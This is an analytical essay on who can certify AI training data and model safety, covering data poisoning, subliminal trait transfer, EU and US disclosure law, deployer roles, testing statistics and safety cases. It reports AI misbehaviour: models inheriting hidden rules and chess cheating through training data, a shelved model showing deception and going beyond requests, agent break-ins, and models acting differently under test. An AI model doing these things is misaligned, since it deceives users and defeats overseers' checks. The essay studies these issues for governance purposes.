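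The experiments do suggest that a percentage is a poor way to certify data against deliberate planting. If a supplier correctly certifies that 99.9999% of its billion documents are free of planted material, 1,000 documents could still be planted, four times as many as the experiments needed. The supplier would do better to certify who was able to add documents and how it checked them. Even thorough checks may not be enough. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that planted influence could survive every data check tested, and recommends auditing the trained model as well.

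### Subliminal learning

A dataset can also affect a model even when a reader would find nothing wrong with it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything related to owls, then trained a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

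A love of owls is harmless, but more worrying traits can pass in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, ran experiments on Qwen models with 9 billion to 35 billion parameters:

- **A skill:** they trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, against 95.2% for the teacher.
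- **A hidden rule:** a teacher learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on its numbers did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for men's names.
- **Cheating:** a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before this training.

Other researchers doubt that the effect is robust. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard instruction used in its training, but in only 12.9% without that instruction. The untrained model mentioned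 them 8.9% of the time.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found the effect only with low-rank training. In the paper's explanation, the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires much the same shift. Other models represent owls differently, so the numbers do not have this effect on them.

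Dubiński and colleagues used low-rank training for all their students, so their results do not answer this objection. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to know whether the original GPT results also depended on low-rank training. The risk to a developer that trains all of a model's weights is still uncertain. The many firms that adapt models with low-rank training are probably more exposed.

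Firms that sell ratings may face a similar problem. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass from an AI judge to a student through the judge's scores alone, though only in some of the 48 set-ups tested. A supplier that uses an AI model to grade answers could therefore pass that model's traits to the customer's model, even if each score looks reasonable on its own.

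Some of this may be detectable. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method for identifying such traits from the changes that low-rank training makes to the student, without seeing the data. But the method requires the student model, which the developer has and the supplier usually does not. The supplier can tell the developer which model generated the data and under what instructions, so that the developer can avoid training a model on the output of a related model that behaves badly. If nobody records this information, it will be hard to reconstruct because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, the same output could have come from many sources.

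### Disclosure duties in the EU and California

The EU and California both require developers to disclose some information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, must publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to name large public datasets, any models on the market used to generate training data, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content (for smaller firms, the top 5% or 1,000 domains). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

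To protect trade secrets, developers need not reveal the exact mix of data, and they have to name a private dataset bought from a third party only if its use is already publicly known. They would therefore have to name a public dataset such as LAION-5B but might not have to name a private collection of clinic records.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five of these summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The EU's AI Office was not due to start enforcing the rule until August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, so this early count may be a poor guide to eventual compliance.

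California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says developers must post high-level summaries of their training data, covering 12 categories of information, for generative AI systems released since January 2022. These categories include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a judge refused in March to suspend the law while the case continues. By July the dispute had reached a federal appeals court.

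Neither law requires anyone to certify that the data is safe. The European summary exists mainly to help people enforce copyright, privacy and other rights. A developer could have listed LAION-5B accurately under either law without knowing that the dataset linked to illegal images.

It seems right to make developers responsible for the public summary, because only they know the final mix of training data. A duty on every supplier would also fall on millions of people who never agreed to supply anything. But developers depend on commercial suppliers for facts they cannot easily check, such as who labelled the records or whether an AI model wrote them. The law could require those suppliers to give their customers accurate records and to warn them about faults discovered later. Sheh and Geappen describe how this works with food, where manufacturers record the batch numbers of their ingredients.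 When an ingredient turns out to be contaminated, its supplier can alert everyone else who bought from the same batch. Similarly, if a labelling firm sold faulty records to five developers, it might be the only organisation that knew who all five were.

People who publish datasets for free should arguably have lighter duties. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because it was public, while outsiders cannot inspect the private datasets behind most leading models. If the law imposed heavy duties on published datasets and none on private ones, fewer people would publish, and fewer faults would be found.

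### Statements a supplier could sign

The table gives some possible statements, using invented details.

| Statement | Who could sign it truthfully | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We collected these pages from the listed sites between January and March." | A web archive | Whether the pages are accurate or harmful |
| "We own these articles and license them for training." | A rights holder | Whether the developer also has unlicensed copies |
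| "On 1 July, no file matched the named lists of illegal images." | An aggregator or developer with the files or their hashes | Images that nobody has identified |
| "Two people labelled each record under the attached instructions and agreed on 97%." | A labelling firm | Whether the instructions were right |
| "The named model wrote this text under the attached instructions." | A seller of generated data | Whether the text carries hidden traits |
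| "This web-scale dataset contains nothing harmful." | Nobody | |
| "Any model trained on this data will be safe." | Nobody | |

In the hospital case, the supplier could have signed the statement about labels in good faith, because both labellers would have followed the instructions and marked the fatal code "routine". The supplier could also have truthfully added "we did not check how individual clinics used these codes", which would have been far more useful. But the start-up would then have had to publish that warning with its model, and the software firm would have had to pass it on to the hospital.

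## What model developers and deployers can vouch for

The start-up, the software firm and the hospital know things no data supplier could, and they make most of the decisions that determine how the finished system behaves.

A developer knows how it trained its model and how the model did in tests. It can change the training, add safeguards or decide not to release the model. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI describes an evaluation that could stop even its own staff from using the model. OpenAI can also make the model refuse more requests from users it considers high-risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to restrict the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

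A deployer knows who will use the system, for what purpose, and how serious a mistake would be. Besides tools and permissions, *Responsibility follows control* lists other controls at deployment, including audit logs, limits on how fast an agent can act, and a way to undo its actions.

Developers and deployers cannot easily do each other's jobs. A developer can fix some problems once for everybody, such as a model repeating sensitive training data. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that a developer cannot fully foresee what will happen when somebody gives its model particular tools in a particular workplace.

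### Facts that neither party holds alone

The patients were harmed because the model treated one appointment code as routine and this hospital used that code for urgent follow-ups.

| Fact | Start-up | Software firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the start-up trained and tested the model | Knows | Knows what the start-up published | Knows what the software firm passed on |
| The model treats the code as routine | Could discover it by testing | Could discover it by testing | Could notice it in the agent's decisions |
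| The agent changes bookings without approval | Does not know the agent exists | Knows, because it chose the default | Knows, if someone read the settings |
| Clinics here use the code for urgent follow-ups | Does not know | Could ask | Clinic staff know, but managers may not |

A test by the start-up might even have been misleading. If the start-up had used the supplier's labels as the correct answers, the model would have scored well by calling urgent appointments routine. Clinic staff at the hospital knew the missing fact, but they probably had no say in the purchase.

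The hospital and the software firm could have combined their knowledge by testing the agent on past bookings, letting it propose changes but not make them. If 1% of bookings were urgent follow-ups under this code, a random sample of 100 bookings would have a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none, and it would take about 300 bookings to reduce that chance to 5%. A nurse who knew how the clinics used their codes could have put ten of these follow-ups into the trial.

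After a successful trial, the two organisations could have signed a statement like this: "We ran version 2.1 of the agent on 300 past bookings, including examples of every code that our clinics use for urgent care. It proposed no delay of more than two days to an urgent appointment." This statement would come closer to certifying the whole system than anything the start-up could sign, but it would apply only to that version of the agent, with those permissions, at that hospital.

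The hospital could also certify that a person approves each change, but this might provide little assurance. A clerk who saw the message "moving a routine appointment" would probably approve it. Reed and colleagues warn that people may come to rubber-stamp an AI system's suggestions, and that a language model's explanation of its own decision can be plausible but false. A useful certificate would therefore specify who approves the changes and whether they see the original record or only the agent's summary.

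### Hosted and open-weight models

By publishing its model's weights, the start-up gave up several powers that it would have kept if it had hosted the model on its own servers.

| Stage | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer can test, change or shelve the model | The developer can do the same |
| Access | The developer can refuse customers or limit features | Anyone with a copy can use it; a download site controls only its own copies |
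| Monitoring | The developer can monitor requests, and the deployer can monitor results | Whoever runs a copy can monitor it; the developer normally sees nothing |
| Updates | The developer can change the model for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but each user decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off for everyone | Each user can switch off their own copy, but nobody can withdraw them all |

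The problem in the last row was one reason OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the company's open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

Members of the US Congress introduced a bill in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to an article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A developer could certify that it has this ability for models it hosts, but not for copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. A strict version of this requirement might therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights.

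As in the Medicare case, a developer may be able to monitor its model and still miss what the model does. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its models' break-in at Hugging Face a week later. A certificate that a developer "can monitor" its model is therefore much weaker than one that specifies what the developer monitors and how quickly someone reviews an alert.

Hosting also has a disadvantage for deployers. If the developer updates a hosted model after the hospital's trial, the results may no longer show how the agent will behave. With an open-weight model, the software firm can keep using the exact file it tested. A developer that hosts its model could offer something similar by announcing changes in advance and keeping the old version available while customers repeat their tests.

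### Whether a certificate survives modification

People who modify a model after its release can remove its safeguards. Whether the original certificate still holds depends on what the developer certified. If the start-up had described its training data, that description would remain true after the software firm's fine-tuning, though it would be incomplete. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the hospital would have test results for the start-up's original model and not for the version it was using.

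One response is to make each company certify its own version. This seems fair to the start-up, which did not choose the fine-tuning data and could not have tested a model that did not exist yet. But the start-up knew when it published the weights that other people would modify them, so it could reasonably be required to certify its decision to publish as well as the model's behaviour at release. It would have to describe how it investigated what the model might do after modification, and why it considered the remaining danger acceptable.

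The software firm would then have to repeat any safety tests whose results its changes might have affected. If the start-up had published the tests along with the weights, repeating them would take far less work than designing new ones.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish three roles among which the EU's AI Act divides duties: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system, and the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority. In the hospital case, the start-up would be the model provider, the software firm would be the system provider, and the hospital would be the deployer. The Act therefore defines "deployer" more narrowly than everyday usage, which would usually include the software firm.

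Model providers must document their training and testing and give information to companies that build on the model. Reed and colleagues note that this information is generic. For example, a developer must document known biases in its data but need not predict how they would affect a particular bank. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act exempts providers of free, open-source models below that level from much of the documentation, so the start-up may have owed the software firm very little information.

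The system provider has the most demanding duties if its system counts as high-risk. It must make the system accurate and robust, design it so that people can oversee it, and complete a conformity assessment. Deployers of high-risk systems have five main duties under Article 26:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign competent people to oversee the system
- ensure the quality of the input data
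- monitor the system and keep logs
- suspend the system if they have reason to think it may present a risk

Reed and colleagues describe most of these as duties to take care, which a hospital could meet even if patients were harmed. The duty to suspend is absolute, so it gives a hospital a reason not to look for problems, much as liability can for a developer. A certificate describing the monitoring would make it harder for the hospital to claim it didn't know about a problem.

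It is unclear whether the hospital's agent would count as high-risk. The Act's high-risk category includes systems for emergency patient triage, and an agent that decides which patients can wait does something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% could not be classified with confidence. In any case, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

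A company's role can also change. Suppose the software firm had sold its agent to hair salons, and the hospital had adapted it to decide which patients to see first. If this new purpose made the system high-risk, the hospital would become its provider. Under a 2026 amendment, the software firm would have to give the hospital technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But these duties wouldn't apply if the firm had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for a high-risk use. The hospital would then have a provider's duties without a right to the information it needed to carry them out.

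Some companies have none of these roles. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies that make tools for agents are often neither model providers nor system providers. This might be true of the company that made the hospital's booking system. It could have built the system to reject any automated change to an urgent appointment, but the Act leaves the company's responsibility for the agent's safety mainly to contracts.

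### The one-third rule for modified models

A separate rule determines when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the line is:

(3 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 10^25 operations

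At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for a large training run, this would take about 2,900 chips for 100 days and cost nearly $14 million. If the software firm's fine-tuning used 10^20 operations, it would fall below the line by a factor of 100,000. The start-up would then remain the model's provider, and the software firm would be responsible only as the agent's provider.

A company above the line has duties only for its modification. For instance, it would add its changes and new training data to the existing documentation. If the company neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original took, the guidelines substitute a fixed line of one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for other models. Oddly, a company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model in the example would become a provider only if it did not know the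 original figure.

The rule has practical advantages. Thousands of companies fine-tune models, and most make changes too small to justify the paperwork required of a frontier developer. A numerical threshold also gives them a clear answer without arguing over whether their changes are "substantial". The Commission accepted that few modifications would reach the threshold at first.

But a modification that takes little computation can have a large effect on safety. The threshold is also higher for larger models, so an extra 2 × 10^24 operations would make a company the provider of a model originally trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, but not of one trained with 3 × 10^25, which may well be more dangerous. If three companies in turn each added 9 × 10^24 operations to the larger model, they would nearly double its training computation without any of them reaching the threshold.

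Gardhouse and colleagues object to regulating agents through technical properties such as training computation, because the risks also depend on the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings. The hospital case supports their objection, since one of the most consequential changes was connecting the agent to a live booking system, which required no training computation.

It might be better to keep the compute threshold for the heaviest duties and require every company that modifies a model commercially to repeat the relevant safety tests. If the modified model did noticeably worse, the company could then have to fix it or tell its customers, however little compute it had used.

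### The dispute over who has the final say

The Act gives each party duties, but in 2026 people in the industry disagreed about who should have final authority. Wang (2026) contrasts two positions in *Final Authority in AI Governance*.

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the model developer Anthropic, argued for technical testing and auditing of frontier models, and for blocking or reversing the release of any model that is not safe enough. The main reason to give developers a strong role is that they see dangerous capabilities first. A hospital cannot tell whether the model behind its booking agent could also help someone build a weapon.

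Wang calls this position "frontier-provider sovereignty". The label fits Anthropic's safety policy, under which the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its executives approve decisions, with outside review in some cases. It fits compulsory testing less well, because an outside tester who could block a release would take authority from developers.

Wang thinks the organisation authorising an action should decide whether it goes ahead, because it knows the circumstances and will bear the consequences. A model developer with the final say would have what Wang calls "authority without consequence". For example, if an agent is about to send a confidential file to an outside law firm, the developer might see only a file transfer, while the agent's owner knows whether it has approved that firm and whether anyone has cleared the file for release.

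Wang works at Ond Holdings, a Toronto company, and the paper promotes a method from Wang's earlier work for recording the approval and outcome of each action an agent takes. Wang acknowledges that this may bias the comparison. Wang scores the two positions on six criteria, and deployers score higher on five. One criterion is whether the arrangement still works across different vendors' systems, which is a selling point of the method. A comparison that gave more weight to detecting hidden dangers might have had a different result. Still, the argument about local knowledge does not depend on the scores, and it fits the hospital case well.

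The paper concludes that developers, or some other authority at the development stage, should decide whether to release a capability or let it use dangerous tools, while deployers should decide whether a particular action may go ahead. If an action involves both kinds of risk, both parties must agree. In the hospital case, the start-up would decide whether to publish the model, and the hospital would decide whether the agent could move an appointment.

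This division seems sensible, but the deployer can decide well only if the developer gives it enough information. Wang considers the objection that developers know about faults that deployers cannot see, and replies that developers should disclose more, but the layered answer does not by itself make them do so. As a reason not to give developers more authority, Wang also cites a transparency index for leading models, on which the average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. That fall is an equally good reason to worry about how deployers will use their authority.

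Even willing companies may fail to pass information on. If the supplier, the start-up and the software firm each had an 80% chance of passing on a warning about the appointment code, it would have reached the hospital about half the time (0.8^3 = 51%). The warning might also have become vaguer at each step. If the start-up had to publish known faults where any deployer could read them, warnings would have to pass through fewer companies.

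Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's disclosure duties for model providers are too general to support hands-on oversight of agents. A system provider may therefore have to design human oversight without knowing enough about how the model fails.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing.

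Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that a new model the company shelved after safety tests "didn't quite meet the bar". According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), Jain was referring to whether the model stayed within the scope of its task and how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model showed what the company viewed as high levels of deception, and that it would go beyond a request without checking back.

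A deployer would struggle to find these faults by itself. If a booking agent gave a false account of its work, a hospital that relied on the agent's reports would think everything was fine. To discover the problem, the hospital would have to compare the reports with the booking system's records, and it might not think to do this until something had gone wrong. The decision is therefore good evidence for giving developers authority over release.

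It also shows that a developer can act on its own test results even when doing so reduces its revenue. That loss generally makes an announcement that a model has failed more believable than an announcement that it has passed. OpenAI may also have benefited, since it was facing criticism over its agents' break-ins and had reason to look careful. IANS notes that the reports do not connect GPT-6.1 Astra to those incidents.

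Outsiders could not tell from Jain's statement how strict OpenAI's requirements were or how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model exceeded its instructions in 2% of test tasks and the limit was 1%. If GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that same month, had scored 0.9%, customers might have wanted to know that the model they were already using had only just passed. They might also have disagreed with the limit. By the end of September, OpenAI had not said whether or when GPT-6.1 Astra might meet its requirements.

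To certify such a decision, OpenAI would have to state the standard, describe the tests and give the results for both models. It could keep details that would help attackers from the public, but somebody outside the company would need to see them. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public partly because OpenAI had to cancel a planned release. If OpenAI had lowered its standard slightly and released the model on schedule, customers would have known only that it had passed the company's tests.

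## Whether AI safety can be certified at all

A model can pass all its developer's tests and still be dangerous, and perhaps no existing test can show that a frontier model is safe. This is the main practical objection to the proposal, because a law cannot fairly require a company to certify what nobody can establish. Under such a law, careless companies would sign certificates that honest ones would have to refuse. Placing the burden of proof on developers would not produce the missing evidence.

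### Process, test results and risk

The strength of this objection depends on what the certificate is about. The start-up in the hospital case might sign any of these statements:

- **Process:** "Two teams tested the model under our written procedure, and a committee with the power to stop the release reviewed their results."
- **Test results:** "On 1 March the model refused 992 of the 1,000 dangerous requests in the attached test."
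- **Risk:** "The chance that this model will contribute to a disaster in its first year is below one in 10,000."

The start-up could establish the statement about process from its own records. It could establish the test results by running the test, and anyone who downloaded the weights could repeat the test. But there is no accepted method for establishing the statement about risk, which is probably closest to what the public takes "certified safe" to mean.

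Some developers have defined how severe an outcome must be for them to treat it as a systemic risk. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. To certify that a model is safe, a company would also need to know how likely such an incident is, which is much harder to determine.

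### How many tests a low failure rate requires

Testing can support a claim about probability, but it takes a very large number of tests to show that a failure is rare. Let p be the chance that a model fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance of happening:

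- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

If the hospital had tested its agent on 300 randomly chosen bookings and found no mistakes, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 1%, or 500 mistakes a year at 50,000 bookings a year. A single failure makes the test considerably longer, because the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials. Supporting a rate of one in a million would then take 4.7 million trials.

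A large developer could probably run three million short trials. If each took ten minutes, 10,000 copies of the model running in parallel would finish in about two days. Checking the results is harder. At five minutes per trial, checking would take 250,000 hours, about a year's work for 140 people. The developer could have another model do the checking, but if that model missed half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would double to 6/n.

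This method doesn't work for catastrophes. The relevant trial would be a whole release, with millions of people using the model for months, and a developer cannot run even 300 of those. Any estimate therefore has to rest partly on reasons to think a disaster is unlikely, and the 3/n rule ignores such reasons. For example, engineers don't need three million trials to show that an agent with no connection to an email system won't send an email. They have far fewer such reasons for a model's own behaviour, because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

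### Why the trials may not resemble real use

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of what will happen after release. This might be roughly true of a booking agent in its first month. But if the hospital then opens a new clinic, or the software firm gives the agent another tool, the old trials no longer cover everything the agent does. A general-purpose model has this problem from the first day, because its users keep finding new things to do with it.

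Random tests can miss failures that people trying to misuse a model could find. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a model give working instructions for a pathogen. Three million random trials would have about a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt. But an attacker can search for one systematically, reuse it, and post it online. For anyone who has the prompt, the failure rate may be close to 100%. Records of how long skilled attackers searched and what they found are more informative than random tests, though neither gives a failure rate for deliberate misuse.

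The model may also behave differently in tests than in real use, and more tests of the same kind would not correct for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that test results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards.

Evaluators can look for this behaviour. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist designed to reveal whether the results might be misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would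 take considerable work. The approach also works only if a model's written reasoning is a reasonably accurate account of what the model is doing.

### What evaluators can measure now

Even without deception, evaluators are finding it harder to measure what the best models can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to half. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

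These results come mainly from tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single figure for a model's capability can therefore be misleading, and a developer that wants to certify that its model cannot do something dangerous has to test for that specific ability.

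The time horizons are uncertain. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that their doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a law required extra safeguards above 20 hours, a model measured at 20 could have a true horizon anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) adds that equal ratios do not mean equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

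Harder tests are also expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. By the time evaluators finish, testing newer models may require even longer tasks.

Benchmarks can overstate a model's abilities as well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. This is one commentator's calculation, and tasks inside a company differ from METR's in many ways, but a gap that large makes it hard to base a legal threshold on either figure.

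A hospital may care more about whether a model is reliable on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

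These figures probably overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But they show how much a certificate can leave out if it reports only a single-try score. An agent often has to get many steps right in a row. If each step had an independent 97% chance of success, a 20-step task would succeed only 54% of the time (0.97^20).

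More access to the developer would help with some of these problems, but not all. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusually deep access studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot judge it. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. If people who have seen the evidence disagree about what it means, certification by one of them will not settle the question.

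### Safety cases

Other industries have long had to make decisions about dangers they cannot measure by trial and error. One of their methods is the safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identifies four components: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

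A short safety case for the hospital's scheduling agent might look like this:

- **Claim:** in this hospital's booking system, the agent cannot delay an urgent appointment by more than two days without a clinician's approval.
- **Argument:** the booking system rejects any such change, whatever the agent tries. It recognises urgent appointments from a list of codes, and the list is complete.
- **Evidence:** engineers have reviewed the rule in the software. They attempted 5,000 forbidden changes in a copy of the system, which rejected them all. The senior nurse in each clinic has confirmed the codes it uses for urgent care.
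- **Scope:** the case holds until someone changes the booking software or the codes.

This argument relies mainly on a simple rule outside the model, so it does not require predicting the model's behaviour. A critic can also see where it might fail. The 5,000 attempts would be worthless if the list of codes were incomplete, so the critic should ask the nurses whether any clinic uses a code in an unofficial way. Asking this might have saved the patients in the original case.

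A frontier developer usually has to defend a much broader claim, such as that its model will not help anyone cause a catastrophe. The simplest argument is that the model isn't capable enough to do so. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that developers could use this argument for the models available when it was written. For more dangerous models, it suggests, they would have to show that safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe.

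OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, says the company had earlier thought its Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and concluded after further tests that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was incapable of such attacks, so it had to base the case for release on safeguards. Evidence about safeguards is generally weaker than evidence that a model lacks a capability, because attackers keep trying to get round them.

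### How developers use safety cases

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of what safety cases might contain. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, think this work uses the term without following enough of the method. In aerospace, the argument that an engine is safe rests on careful decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of it. They object that in AI the argument often begins when the model is finished, and amounts to saying that the developer didn't find a problem. They also found a published example that claimed a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks and presented evidence, but gave no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

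They warn that a badly made safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. They also discuss a related worry from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases may be bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A company that has to argue for one conclusion will look for support for it. But it would face the same temptation when writing any other document it needed for a release, and a safety case at least opens each step of the argument to criticism.

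OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

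OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

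Some of these claims are well suited to certification. An inspector could test the 35-second limit by ordering a halt and timing it. The inspector would find it much harder to establish that OpenAI would notice misconduct in time to give the order, since the company took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach. The whole argument could still fail if a model caused harm in a way nobody had thought to include.

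### Certifying the process

One reply to the practical objection is to accept that companies cannot certify the risk and ask them to certify their process instead. Aviation largely takes this approach to software. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes DO-178C, a standard that requires documentation and traceability throughout the life of aircraft software so that authorities can audit it.

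Process certificates could also help produce better standards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. A rule that made developers run tests and disclose the results would give governments more evidence for deciding what to require later.

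Under process certification, a company can follow every procedure and still produce a dangerous model. Aviation engineers can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, but nobody can yet do this for most of a large model's behaviour. People may also come to treat compliance as the goal. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear regulation in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials and companies overlooked uncomfortable knowledge while serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. A process certificate is therefore most useful if the process includes people with the authority and some incentive to find faults.

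### Expiry dates and new tests

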